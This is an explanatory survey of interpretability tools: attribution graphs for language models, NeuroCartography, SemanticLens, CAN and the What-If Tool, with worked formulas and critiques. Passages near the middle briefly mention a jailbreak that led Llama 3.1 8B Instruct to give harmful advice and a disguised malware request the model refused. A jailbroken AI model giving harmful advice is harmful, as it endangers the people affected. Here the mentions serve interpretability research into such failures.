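For any one prompt, they therefore add back the transcoder's errors as separate nodes. They also fix the attention weights and the scaling factors at the values the original model computed. The result gives exactly the same output as the original, and the direct effect of one feature on another becomes simple multiplication:

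effect of *s* on *t* = *aₛ* × *wₛₜ*

Here *aₛ* is the activation of the earlier feature, and *wₛₜ* is how much each unit of it adds to the later feature's input. The calculation resembles Activation Atlas's attributions, but it is exact here, because only weighted sums lie between one feature and the next. The name that these graphs share with Summit's conceals several differences:

| | Summit's graph | Language-model graph |
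|---|---|---|
| Covers | All training photographs of a class | One prompt |
| Nodes | Neurons | Features, input tokens, errors and possible next tokens |
| Links | How often a neuron is among the five main contributors to another | How much a feature adds to or subtracts from another |
| Basis for choosing nodes | Activity and connections | Influence on the output |
| Inhibition | Almost never appears | Appears between active features |

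The full graph for even a short prompt can have millions of links, so Ameisen and colleagues also cut it down. They ignore the signs of the links, rescale the links into each node so that they sum to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths from a feature to the output. Suppose 70% of the input to the token "Austin" comes from a feature that promotes saying "Austin", and 30% comes directly from a "Texas" feature. If "Texas" also provides 60% of the first feature's input, its total influence is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72. PageRank adds up paths in a similar way, but this calculation traces them back from the output, whereas Summit starts from whatever is active. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence.

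They also tested how well three measures predict a feature's importance. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in turn and recorded how much the model's output changed. The feature's total influence predicted the change best, followed by its direct link to the output and then its activation. They tested a language model, and Summit uses more than activation, but the result is a good reason not to assume that the most active neurons in an image classifier are the most important.

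### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude Haiku 3.5. One prompt was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model correctly completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out the state first or memorized a direct association between Dallas and Austin.

The researchers labelled the features by looking at texts that activate them, and grouped features with similar roles by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and the word "capital" activates features that promote naming a capital. Both paths lead to features that promote saying "Austin". The graph also has direct links from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model appears to use the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time.

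They then changed the features in the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model answered with other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital made it give answers that weren't capitals.

The most convincing test used a second prompt, with Oakland in place of Dallas. The researchers ran the original prompt again, but suppressed the "Texas" features and activated the "California" features from the second prompt. The model then output "Sacramento". If it had only memorized a link between Dallas and Austin, replacing the state partway through the computation should not have produced the capital of California. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed a stronger intervention.

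But interventions can make a graph look better than it is. Ameisen and colleagues point out that a direct link between two features is almost certain to pass their test, because the experiment uses the same fixed weights as the graph. The informative results are the effects further along, especially on the model's answer. They also often had to push features well below zero to change the answer, which suggests that each group of features captures only part of the mechanism.

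### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes. Even in those cases, the simplified diagrams show only a small part of what the model does.

One of the main gaps in the graph comes from fixing the attention weights. When the model picks the year World War II ended from three options, the graph shows that it answers "B" because of features that follow the letter B. It doesn't show why the model attended to that option, which is the interesting part. The transcoder's errors can also hide parts of the computation. For a disguised request to write malware, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused.

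The graph also leaves out inactive features by default. For example, Claude Haiku 3.5 has features for being unable to answer a question, which the names of familiar people suppress. To explain why the model answers, one has to know why these features are off.

The graphs are also less reliable across many layers. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the replacement and the original model, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions, with a cosine of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. A graph is therefore useful for suggesting hypotheses, but any particular path may be wrong.

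Each graph also explains only one prompt. Summit was meant to spare users from comparing explanations of single images, but the newer method requires such comparisons again. In a review by five organizations, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors list merging graphs from several prompts as an open problem. Ameisen and colleagues examined the transcoder's weights directly to try to find links that hold for every prompt. Many of the strongest weights connected features that were never active together, so they had no effect in practice. Restricting the analysis to two-digit addition gave much clearer results. For example, features for adding numbers that end in 6 and 9 feed features for sums that end in 5.

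### Public viewers, and where the method stands in 2026

Anthropic published interactive graphs alongside both papers. Its *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library for making graphs of openly available models, and a viewer on Neuronpedia where anyone can enter a prompt, follow the links and group features without writing code. By August 2025, users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. Lin's *Interpretability Orgs, Assemble!* (2025) announced that users could also change features in the viewer and watch the effect on the output. This is an advantage over Summit, where users can explore a graph but can't test it.

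Researchers at several organizations have reproduced many of the original findings, mostly on small models. They have also started to explain attention, which had been a gap. Kamath and colleagues added explanations of attention to Anthropic's graphs in July 2025. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports that by April 2026 Neuronpedia could make graphs of the small model Qwen3-1.7B that replace its attention layers with sparse features as well. Selecting one of these features shows which pairs of other features make it attend from one token to another.

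Other groups have extended the method beyond text. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that process both images and words, but human experts still have to work out the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) makes graphs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] and compares their predictions with the effect of switching off features in the original model. It reports about the same accuracy as Ameisen and colleagues found in a similar test, although the 86 outputs it examined came from its own case studies.

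Reading the graphs is still slow, and two projects try to automate parts of it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups features by what activates them and what they affect, then has a language model describe each group and score the descriptions. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, this method found groups responsible for a jailbreak that made the model give harmful advice, and changing those groups changed the model's behaviour. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (2026) uses only the shape of the graph. In models that answer questions from retrieved documents, correct answers tended to have deeper and better-connected graphs than answers unfaithful to the documents, so the researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart.

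Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) suggests that a feature's connections to later parts of the model help predict whether changing it will alter the model's behaviour. This supports the decision to rank features by their effects. Even with these advances, nobody should use the graphs to certify that a model is safe. Lindsey and colleagues warned in 2025 that their method could easily miss the computation that matters most for safety. Most later work adds coverage or saves labour without removing that risk.

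The replacement features may not always be necessary. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (ICML 2026) reports that MLP neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as the features of sparse autoencoders. In a subject-verb agreement test, about 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour. Like Summit, the method builds its graphs from neurons, but it uses gradients to find the ones that affect the answer.

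## NeuroCartography: groups of neurons that detect the same thing

In a Summit graph, two neurons that detect dog faces appear as separate nodes, and the user has to notice that their pictures match. InceptionV1 has many such duplicates. For example, neurons 460 and 483 of mixed4c both respond to dog faces and are active at similar places in a photograph. Park and colleagues built NeuroCartography at Georgia Tech to find such neurons automatically and draw them as one node. Fred Hohman, who had led the work on Summit, was on the team, which published the tool through the 2021 IEEE VIS visualization conference.

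NeuroCartography groups neurons within a layer if they seem to detect the same thing, such as the faces of different dog breeds. It also places the neurons of all layers on a map, where neurons that tend to respond to the same photographs lie close together. A neuron for dog faces and one for dog tails should therefore be close together on the map but belong to different groups.

### Neurons with the same top photographs

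For each neuron, the program ranks the 1.2 million training photographs by the largest value in the neuron's activation map and keeps the top 200. Two neurons that detect the same thing should share many of these. The program measures the overlap with the Jaccard similarity, which is the number of photographs in both sets divided by the number in at least one:

*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If two neurons share 100 of their 200 photographs, the two sets contain 300 different photographs between them, so *s* is 1/3.

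Comparing every pair of neurons takes time that grows with the square of their number. NeuroCartography avoids this with two standard techniques, min-hashing and locality-sensitive hashing.

Min-hashing puts all the photographs in a random order and records which of each neuron's 200 comes first. For any two neurons, each photograph in their combined sets is equally likely to come first, and the records match only if the first one is in both sets. The chance of a match is therefore exactly *s*. In the example, 100 of the 300 photographs would produce a match, so the chance is 1/3.

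Locality-sensitive hashing repeats this with many random orders and divides each neuron's records into *b* bands of *r* records. Within a band, the program puts neurons into the same bucket if all *r* records are identical. Two neurons go into the same group if they share a bucket in at least one band, so the program never has to go through all the pairs. One record matches with probability *s*, and a whole band matches with probability *s*ʳ. All *b* bands fail to match with probability (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ, which gives:

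P(same group) = 1 − (1 − *s*ʳ)ᵇ

A larger *r* keeps dissimilar neurons apart, and a larger *b* gives similar neurons more chances to meet. Park and colleagues use *r* = 3 and *b* = 2,000 for the top photographs. They use *r* = 15 and *b* = 20 for a later comparison of activation maps. The formula gives these chances:

| Similarity *s* | Top photographs (*r* = 3, *b* = 2,000) | Activation maps (*r* = 15, *b* = 20) |
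|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.22 | almost 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.86 | almost 0 |
| 0.2 | almost 1 | almost 0 |
| 0.7 | almost 1 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | almost 1 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | almost 1 | 0.99 |

The settings for the top photographs are lenient. Two neurons with a similarity of 0.1 share only about 36 of their 200 photographs, but still have an 86% chance of being matched. This leniency is partly justified because two sets of 200 drawn at random from 1.2 million photographs would usually share none.

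Hashing probably saves little time on a network as small as InceptionV1. Computing 6,000 records from 200 photographs takes about 1.2 million steps per neuron, while looking up the same 200 photographs in the sets of 10,000 other neurons would take about 2 million. Hashing saves more time as the number of neurons grows. Most of the computing time went on running all the photographs through the network twice, which took about five hours each time. As with Summit, computing everything for all 1,000 classes took less than a day.

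### Neurons active in the same places

Neurons that detect cars and neurons that detect roads will respond strongly to many of the same photographs, because cars are usually on roads. The program therefore checks each of these rough groups again to see whether the neurons are active at the same positions in the photographs.

NeuroCartography samples up to 100 photographs from the top sets of the group's members. For each photograph, it marks the positions in every activation map where the activation is above zero, then computes the Jaccard similarity between neurons' marked positions. For example, suppose a layer has a 14-by-14 grid, and one car neuron is active at 30 positions and another at 32. If they share 28 of the 34 positions where at least one is active, their similarity is 28/34, or 0.82. If a road neuron is active at 40 positions and shares five with the first car neuron, their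 similarity is 5/65, or 0.08. The two car neurons have a 65% chance of being matched on this photograph, while the car and road neurons have almost none.

The rule is looser than the table suggests, because two neurons need to match on only one of the sampled photographs to be grouped. A similarity of 0.6 gives about a 1% chance of a match on a single photograph. If two neurons had that similarity on all 100 photographs, and the program hashed each photograph independently, the chance of grouping them would be about 61%. One unusual photograph, such as a close-up in which a car covers most of the road, could also group two neurons that are normally active in different places.

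Because the cut-off is at zero, an activation of 0.1 also counts as much as one of 20, although Park and colleagues describe the "yes" positions as highly activated. In mixed5b, the grid has only 7 by 7 positions, so a dog's eye and nose can easily fall into the same one. Overlap is therefore weaker evidence of a shared meaning in late layers than in early ones.

### A map of neurons that are active together

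To build the map, the program needs pairs of related neurons. Given a photograph, it lists the neurons that have it among their top 200 photographs, shuffles the list and pairs each neuron with the next one. This gives far fewer pairs than comparing every neuron with every other.

Each neuron also gets a vector, a list of numbers that the program learns. For every related pair *i* and *j*, it adjusts the vectors to reduce this quantity:

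−log σ(*Vᵢ* · *Vⱼ*) − Σ*ₘ* [ log(1 − σ(*Vᵢ* · *Vₘ*)) + log(1 − σ(*Vⱼ* · *Vₘ*)) ]

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term is small when the vectors of the related pair point the same way. The sum runs over ten neurons picked at random, which the program treats as unrelated to the pair. It is small when their vectors point away from those of the pair.

Each step pulls the vectors of related neurons together, and the pull weakens as they get closer. The pull moves *Vᵢ* by 0.01 × (1 − σ(*Vᵢ* · *Vⱼ*)) × *Vⱼ*. When the dot product is 0, σ is 0.5 and *Vᵢ* moves by 0.005 × *Vⱼ*. When the dot product is 3, σ is 0.95 and *Vᵢ* moves about a tenth as far. The random neurons push the two vectors away, which stops all the vectors from collapsing into one clump. Some of the random neurons will be related to the pair, so using too many adds noise.

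Neurons can also end up close together without ever being paired. If the program pairs "dog face" with "dog tail" and "dog tail" with "collar", pulling each pair together also brings "dog face" and "collar" closer. UMAP then projects the vectors onto a plane.

Neurons near each other on the map tend to be active together but need not detect similar things, as with the single-cell features on Kendiukhov's final map. The map can therefore provide information that the groups don't. In the paper's example, a user selects a group for dog faces and sees that one member, neuron 734 of mixed4e, is far from the others. Its nearest neighbours respond to furry bodies and furry heads, so it may respond to furry dogs in particular.

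### The concept cascade

The tool's main display is a graph for one class, much like Summit's but with groups as nodes. Each link averages Summit's influence counts over the neurons in the two groups it connects. Like Summit, the tool doesn't measure how much each node contributes to the class's logit.

The concept cascade lets a user follow one concept through all the later layers, whereas each link in a Summit graph connects only neighbouring layers. When the user clicks on a group, the program sets every value in the activation maps of the group's neurons to 1, without using a photograph, and runs the rest of the network forward. The display then shows which groups in later layers become active.

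The cascade is closer to an experiment than counting activations is, but its input is very artificial. In a photograph, neurons for dog faces are active in one region while many other neurons are also active, and some of those might suppress a neuron that responds in the cascade.

A map filled with ones also contains no shapes. Suppose a later neuron detects the right-hand edge of a face, using weights of +1, 0 and −1 for three positions side by side. Where the face ends, the three activations might be 1, 1 and 0, so the total is 1 and the neuron is active. On a map of ones the total is always 0, so the neuron is inactive and the cascade leaves it out. The value 1 is also arbitrary, and may be weak for one neuron and strong for another. The cascade therefore shows what a group could excite through the network's weights, which may differ from what it does excite when the network processes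 an image of a dog.

### Dog faces, curves and watermarks

Park and colleagues started one cascade from a dog-face group in mixed4c that they had found in the graph for "Maltese dog". It activated more dog-face groups in the next layers, and later a group for furry dog faces. It also activated groups that matter for other breeds, such as the beagle and the Appenzeller. The researchers call this a "backbone" pathway because related classes share it. Sharing makes sense in a network that must distinguish 120 breeds, but the individual steps are uncertain because the input is artificial. The cascade also activated groups for bear faces and black dog faces, which have little to do with white Maltese dogs.

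Another cascade began with a neuron in an inner layer of mixed3b that detects curves in one orientation, and it led to more curve detectors in later layers. Other researchers had already found curve detectors in InceptionV1 by going through neurons by hand, so this was a useful check that the tool can find real features.

Comparing top photographs put these neurons in one group, but comparing activation maps separated them. A round plate activates one detector along its left side and another along its right, so their activation maps hardly overlap. Whether the neurons "detect the same thing" depends on whether that means curves in general or curves facing a certain way, and NeuroCartography always uses the narrower definition.

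On the map, a few neurons lay very far from all the others, and their example patches showed watermarks, the lettering that photographers and agencies stamp over their pictures. When the researchers selected one of these neurons, number 337 in mixed5b, its closest neighbours were also watermark neurons, including some in mixed4c and mixed4e. The clustering had independently grouped it with three other watermark neurons in mixed5b.

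Park and colleagues attribute the isolation to the fact that a watermark can appear on a photograph of anything. Watermark neurons are therefore often active together, but rarely with the neurons for any particular kind of object. The size of the gap is weak evidence for this explanation, because distances between clusters on a UMAP plot are unreliable. The patches and the separate clustering do support it. The map can't show whether watermarks affect any of the network's answers.

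### What crowd workers made of the groups

To find out whether the groups make sense to people, Park and colleagues ran a study with 244 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each question showed example patches for six neurons. In most questions, five neurons came from one group and the sixth was picked at random from the rest of the network. In the others, all six were picked at random. The workers, who knew that a question might contain no group, selected the neurons they thought belonged together and described what these had in common.

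The researchers made 99 sets of six neurons: 43% from NeuroCartography's groups, 43% from groups they had picked by hand, and 14% fully random. They collected 3,374 judgements:

| | Baseline | NeuroCartography | Hand-picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 30.6% | 11.8% | 6.1% |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The false-positive rate is how often workers selected a neuron that didn't belong. Its baseline comes from the random sets and measures how readily people see patterns in unrelated pictures. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) is the chance that a true member of a group scores higher than an intruder, where a neuron's score is the share of workers who selected it. Guessing would give 0.5. To compare the descriptions, the researchers used a language model that gives phrases such as "dots" and "round objects" similar vectors.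 The baseline for this comparison is the average similarity between descriptions of different sets.

People could therefore recognize most of the tool's groups, and they largely agreed on what the groups showed. They selected the intruder about twice as often as they did with hand-picked groups, a reasonable trade-off for not having to sort thousands of neurons by hand.

The task was fairly easy, though, because the intruder could come from anywhere in the network. It could be a stripe detector among five dog-face detectors. A harder test would take the intruder from the same rough group, such as a road neuron among car neurons, and would show whether comparing activation maps is worthwhile. Some of the patches on the screen may also have come from the same photographs, because neurons were grouped together when they shared top photographs. The researchers had also chosen the values of *r*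 partly because these gave groups with coherent patches, which is close to what the study measured.

The study also tested only how the groups look. Two neurons with matching patches might have different effects later in the network, and the workers' answers could not show this. Park and colleagues suggest removing neurons from a group and tracking the network's accuracy to see whether the remaining neurons can take over.

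### Mixed meanings and missing names

NeuroCartography can only group whole neurons, even when a neuron is polysemantic. If most of the top 200 photographs for the mixed4e neuron that responds to both cats and cars show cats, the neuron may be grouped with cat neurons, and the display won't show that it also responds to cars. The clustering needs only activations and top photographs, so it could in principle run on sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons.

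NeuroCartography also doesn't name the groups. The researchers wrote labels such as "dog face" themselves after looking at the patches, and they list automatic labelling as future work.

Other developers of visual tools have pointed out related limits. *ConceptExplainer* (2022) notes that the concepts NeuroCartography discovers depend on the layer, which may help model developers with debugging, but *ConceptExplainer* is meant for non-experts. *CAN* (Li, Jeong and colleagues, 2024) says that methods like NeuroCartography are general because they need no labels, but that without labels it can be hard to tell exactly why the neurons are related.

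Vision-language models such as CLIP made it practical to label neurons automatically. CLIP converts both pictures and phrases into vectors in the same space, so a picture of a dog gets a vector close to the one for the word "dog". If a program can turn a neuron into such a vector, a user can search for neurons by typing words.

### SemanticLens: searching neurons with words

Of the tools discussed here, SemanticLens develops this idea furthest (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025, *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*). For each neuron, it collects the images that activate the neuron most, usually 30 for networks trained on ImageNet. In most networks, it then crops each image to the part that the neuron responded to. A vision-language model turns every crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors represents the neuron.

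To search for neurons, the program turns the user's phrase into a vector as well and gives each neuron this score:

score = cosine(neuron, phrase) − cosine(neuron, empty phrase)

If a neuron's vector has a cosine of 0.27 with "an image of a close up of watermarks" and 0.20 with the same phrase without its last word, its score is the difference, 0.07. The positive score shows that "watermarks" adds to the match beyond the wording about an image. Repeating the calculation with a long list of possible labels gives a name to each neuron that fits one. The rest stay unlabelled, and a person can look at them separately.

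NeuroCartography's researchers came across watermark neurons by noticing an odd spot on a map, while SemanticLens lets a user search for them by typing "watermark". In ResNet50v2, a network trained on ImageNet, this search found neurons for watermarks and other lettering on images. A search for "person" found one neuron for hijabs and another for dark skin. The network used the dark-skin neuron as evidence for "steel drum", which could lead to unfair treatment of people in photographs. Dreyer and colleagues also found a neuron for bioluminescence, and gave the label "dog" to 146 of the 2,048 neurons in the network's last main block. They found none for the cattle breeds Angus and Hereford, and suggest that such gaps show where more training photographs might help.

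SemanticLens combines easily with attribution, which NeuroCartography lacked. It passes a class's score backwards through the network and divides the score among the neurons that contributed. It can then draw a graph in which each node is a set of neurons with the same label and each link shows how much one set contributed to another. In the graph for "ox", a neuron labelled "long fur" relied on a "grass" neuron in the layer before, which suggests that the "long fur" neuron detects long-haired animals on grass.

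NeuroCartography's map did not show whether watermarks affect InceptionV1's answers. These attributions show that a watermark neuron in ResNet50v2 contributed strongly to "ox", "Lakeland terrier", "bulletproof vest" and "safe". ResNet50v2 is a different network, but both learned from ImageNet, so watermarks may well affect some of InceptionV1's answers too.

Fraunhofer HHI, the German research institute where the team works, offers an online demo in which users can try the search.

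### Oxen, palm trees and carts

Labels and attributions together make it possible to audit whether a network relies on the right features. Dreyer and colleagues listed valid features of an ox, such as curved horns and a wide muzzle, and features that only tend to appear alongside oxen, such as carts, palm trees and grassland. They compared every neuron that contributed noticeably to "ox" with both lists. ResNet50v2 used neurons for horns and short, rough fur, but also for palm trees, carts and Indian people. An older network, VGG-16, relied on carts and savannah but not on palm trees.

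They tested this by having an image generator draw pictures with the misleading features and no ox. When a picture had only one such feature, ResNet50v2 gave real ox photographs a higher "ox" logit than the picture more than 98% of the time. For pictures of an Indian person pulling a cart under palm trees, this figure fell to 91%, and "ox" was among the network's top five answers for more than half of the pictures. With savannah in place of the palm trees, the figure was below 90% for both networks. The pictures with palm trees affected ResNet50v2 much more than VGG-16, as expected from the audit.

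This is good evidence that the labels picked out features that matter, and that these features matter mainly in combination. It resembles the baseball and noodle experiments in Activation Atlas, but instead of spotting the palm trees in a picture of the network's activations, somebody had to put them on the list or notice them among the neurons that matched nothing on it.

The team repeated the comparison with lists of valid features for 26 other ImageNet classes. In every class, some of the relevant neurons matched none of the listed features. For example, the network used snow as evidence for "shovel" and children as evidence for "screwdriver".

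### Plasters and rulers in a skin-cancer classifier

The medical experiment used a version of VGG-16 that distinguishes melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from everything else in close-up photographs of skin. The data came from a public collection of 25,331 images. Doctors look for melanoma with the ABCDE rule (asymmetry, border, colour, diameter and evolving). Dreyer and colleagues wrote a list of phrases for these signs, such as "ragged border" and "blue-white veil", and another for things that should be irrelevant, such as hairs, plasters and rulers. They matched the neurons to these phrases with a version of CLIP trained on skin images.

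The classifier had learned several valid signs, including the blue-white veil and irregular streaks. But it also had neurons for red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales. Red skin and plasters counted strongly towards "other", and scales counted slightly more towards melanoma. A plaster beside a melanoma could therefore make the classifier more likely to miss it.

The researchers tried two repairs. In the first, they removed the neurons with misleading labels, 40 of the 512 in the layer before the output. In the second, they retrained the network without the affected images and pasted plasters, rulers and red tints at random onto the remaining ones, so that these features would stop being useful clues. Both repairs improved accuracy on clean images, especially for melanoma, where it rose from 71.4% to 72.8%.

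The repairs differed much more when the team added rulers, plasters or a red tint to clean test images. Retraining made the network far less sensitive to all three. Removing the neurons helped only slightly, and a red tint still lowered accuracy on images without melanoma by more than 20%.

One likely reason is that neurons with other labels, or with none, also carried information about redness. If so, a list of all the neurons labelled "red skin" leaves out parts of the network that respond to red skin. NeuroCartography's groups could be incomplete in the same way, even if they are coherent.

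Besides imitating red skin, the tint changes the colour of the mole itself, which a melanoma classifier ought to use. It mixes 30% of a pinkish colour into every pixel, so a brown pixel with red, green and blue values of 120, 80 and 50 becomes 153, 94 and 80. This could explain why the tint hurt accuracy on images without melanoma even though the red-skin neuron had counted towards "other".

### How far to trust automatic labels

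Dreyer and colleagues checked their labels with generated pictures. If a neuron really detects strawberries, pictures of strawberries should activate it more than pictures of other things. They made 40 pictures for each possible label and gave each neuron's label a score from 0, if its pictures activated the neuron least of all, to 1, if they activated it most. They compared SemanticLens with two other labelling methods. CLIP-Dissect checks whether a neuron is active on the images that CLIP associates with a word, and INVERT uses images that people have labelled. Some of the results were:

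| Network and list of labels | Random labels | INVERT | CLIP-Dissect | SemanticLens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50v2, ImageNet classes | 0.06 | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50v2, objects and their parts | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
| VGG13, objects, parts, colours and textures | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.39 |

All three methods did much better than random labels, but none was best in every case. SemanticLens was weak on VGG13 with the longer list. Dreyer and colleagues suspect that neurons in VGG networks are harder to interpret, so averaging their top images gives a blurred vector.

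Polysemantic neurons make this problem worse, since an average of cats and cars may resemble neither. SemanticLens doesn't split such neurons, but it can flag them. It sorts a neuron's top images into two clusters and combines the vectors in each. The neuron's score is 1 minus the cosine between the two combined vectors. It might be 0.7 if one cluster shows cats and the other cars (a cosine of 0.3), but only 0.1 if both show dogs (a cosine of 0.9). In studies with more than 218 crowd workers, this score and similar ones for clarity and similarity had correlations above 0.74 with people's judgements.

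The scores depend on the top images, however. A neuron whose 30 strongest images all show cats will seem to detect only cats, even if it also responds somewhat less strongly to cars.

By these measures, vision transformers were harder to interpret than ResNets. When the researchers penalized a network during training for having many active neurons, its neurons became clearer, less polysemantic and less redundant.

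Neurons are redundant here only in the sense that the vision-language model gives them similar vectors. Dreyer and colleagues point out that a neuron for a zebra's stripes and one for a fish's stripes could have similar vectors, although the network needs both to tell the two animals apart. NeuroCartography's crowd workers might also have grouped these two neurons together.

### Comparing two networks

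Automatic labels also make it easier to compare networks, which is hard with activation atlases. Haekyu Park and others from the NeuroCartography team later worked on comparing networks with a system called ConceptEvo. According to Dreyer and colleagues, ConceptEvo learns a map from neurons that are active together in one network, as NeuroCartography does. It then places images on that map, and places neurons from other networks using the images that activate them most.

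CAN, short for "concept-aligned neurons", instead uses CLIP-Dissect to label the neurons of two networks with words. It arranges the labels in a tree that runs from general terms such as "animal" down to single dog breeds. Bars beside each term show what share of each network's neurons detect it. A UMAP plot positions neurons from both networks by how well they match each label. A region with dots from only one network suggests that the other has no similar neurons.

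Li and colleagues trained one network on the 550 ImageNet classes for artificial things and another on the 450 for natural things. Both had neurons for underwater scenes, which detected snorkels and oxygen masks in the first network and anemone fish and sea slugs in the second. In the first network, the neurons that matched "sled dog" responded to dogs pulling sleds, while in the second they responded to huskies and similar breeds, mostly photographed in residential areas. This difference isn't visible from the label alone, so the tool also shows the images that activate each neuron.

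In another comparison, the researchers altered photographs slightly to fool a network. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 31.8% of them correctly, while a version trained to resist such attacks classified 69.5% correctly. On these photographs, no neuron in the ordinary network matched "seat", but the resistant one still detected barber chairs and rocking chairs. The ordinary network's neurons also matched a picture of a cake with "minibus" and "police van".

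CAN also shows how errors in the labelling model carry over into the neuron labels. CLIP-Dissect gave some dog neurons the labels "Tyson", "Leo" and "Bailey". Li and colleagues suspect that CLIP had learned these from captions in which people named their pets. Such wrong labels are easy to spot, but a plausible one, such as "adult" for a neuron that detects a kind of bird, could mislead a user who doesn't look at the images.

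## The What-If Tool: editing a data point and watching the prediction

Unlike the other three tools, the What-If Tool needs only a sample of data and a trained model it can query, with no access to the model's internals. This black-box design suits the questions Wexler and colleagues wanted users to ask, such as "How would the prediction change if this person were older?" That question means the same thing for a neural network as for a much simpler model, so a user can make the same edit to a data point and compare the two models' predictions.

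The What-If Tool's developers wanted users to test ideas about a model's behavior by clicking instead of writing code. At first they also hoped to reach journalists, activists and civil society groups. But users needed a trained model and a dataset, so most of them had some experience with machine learning.

### One person, two predictions

The running example in the What-If Tool paper uses a well-known census dataset. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced it to a 1994 US Census Bureau survey. The dataset describes 48,842 people by 14 features, including age, education, weekly working hours and capital gain, which is profit from selling assets such as shares. The task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.

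Wexler and colleagues trained a multi-layer neural network and a linear classifier on this task, then loaded 500 people from the test data into the tool. Each model gives every person a score between 0 and 1 for high income. By default, the tool treats a score of at least 0.5 as a prediction of high income.

When a user loads two such models, the tool plots one model's scores against the other's. People near the diagonal get similar scores from both, so the interesting cases are those far from it. The researchers picked a person with a capital gain of $3,411 for whom the network predicted low income, with a score of 0.336, and the linear model predicted high income.

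Clicking on a person opens a list of their features. The user can edit any value, rerun the models and see how the scores change. When the researchers raised this person's capital gain to $20,000, the network's score jumped to 0.991. The network now predicted high income, as the linear model did both before and after the edit.

Users can also delete a value, but *Edit a Datapoint*, a guide from Google PAIR, the research group behind the tool, warns that missing values make some models behave incorrectly. A change in score after a deletion may therefore reflect how the model handles missing values rather than how much the feature matters.

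### The most similar person with a different prediction

To edit a data point, the user has to decide what to change. The tool can also search the loaded data for a counterfactual example, the most similar data point that received a different prediction.

The term comes from Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017), which proposed telling people which small change would have altered an automated decision, for instance that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured a loan. Their method uses an optimizer to generate a data point that is close to the original and gets the desired score. The What-If Tool uses a real person's data instead. DEEL's *Naive CounterFactuals* traces this older idea to Dasarathy's "nearest unlike neighbor" of 1991.

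"Most similar" needs a definition, because age is in years, capital gain is in dollars and occupation isn't a number at all. The tool computes a distance for each feature *k*:

- For a number, *dₖ* = |*xₖ* − *x′ₖ*| / σ*ₖ*, the difference between the two people divided by the feature's standard deviation in the data.
- For a category, *dₖ* = 0 if the two people match. Otherwise, *dₖ* is the chance that two people picked at random would match.

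By default, the tool adds up these distances, which gives the L1 distance. Users can instead choose the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared distances.

The table works through one comparison. The capital gains come from the paper's example, and the other values are made up. The standard deviations and the matching chance come from the software company YData's statistical profile of 32,561 people in the census data. The tool would instead calculate them from the people loaded into it.

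| Feature | Selected person | Candidate | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 42 | 39 | 3 / 13.6 | 0.22 |
| Hours per week | 40 | 45 | 5 / 12.3 | 0.40 |
| Capital gain | $3,411 | $0 | 3,411 / 7,385 | 0.46 |
| Occupation | Sales | Repair work | Chance of a match | 0.10 |
| All other features | | | The same | 0 |

The L1 distance is 1.18 and the L2 distance is 0.66. The choice of distance can change which person the tool finds. Someone who differs by 1.0 on one feature is closer under L1 than someone who differs by 0.3 on each of four features (1.0 against 1.2), but farther under L2 (1.0 against 0.6). With L1, the tool therefore tends to find people who differ on fewer features, which makes the comparison easier to read.

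The rule for categories strongly affects the results. The United States is the native country of nearly 90% of the people, so a difference in country adds about 0.80 to the distance between two people. A difference in sex adds 0.56, but a difference in occupation adds only 0.10, because no occupation is very common. The rule also does not account for how similar two categories are, so Mexico is as far from El Salvador as from the United States.

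This may help explain why occupation appears in both of Google's other published examples. In Wexler and colleagues' September 2018 launch announcement and Google PAIR's *A Walkthrough with UCI Census Data*, the nearest counterfactual differed slightly in age and had a different occupation. Neither example is good evidence that occupation has an especially large effect on the model's predictions.

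Dividing by the standard deviation can also give misleading distances. In YData's profile, 159 people have a recorded capital gain of $99,999, which inflates the standard deviation so much that a gain of $3,411 looks close to zero. Wachter and colleagues instead divide by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median), because a few extreme values hardly affect it. But about 92% of people have no capital gain, so the median absolute deviation for this feature is zero and their formula would divide by zero. No simple rule works well for every column, but users can supply their own distance function when using the tool in a notebook.

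Google PAIR's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the search works for other models. With more than two classes, any other class counts as a different prediction. If the model predicts a number, the two predictions must differ by at least a set amount, by default one standard deviation of all the predictions. The distance normally leaves out features that are unique to each data point, such as images, so it would not compare pixels for an image classifier like InceptionV1.

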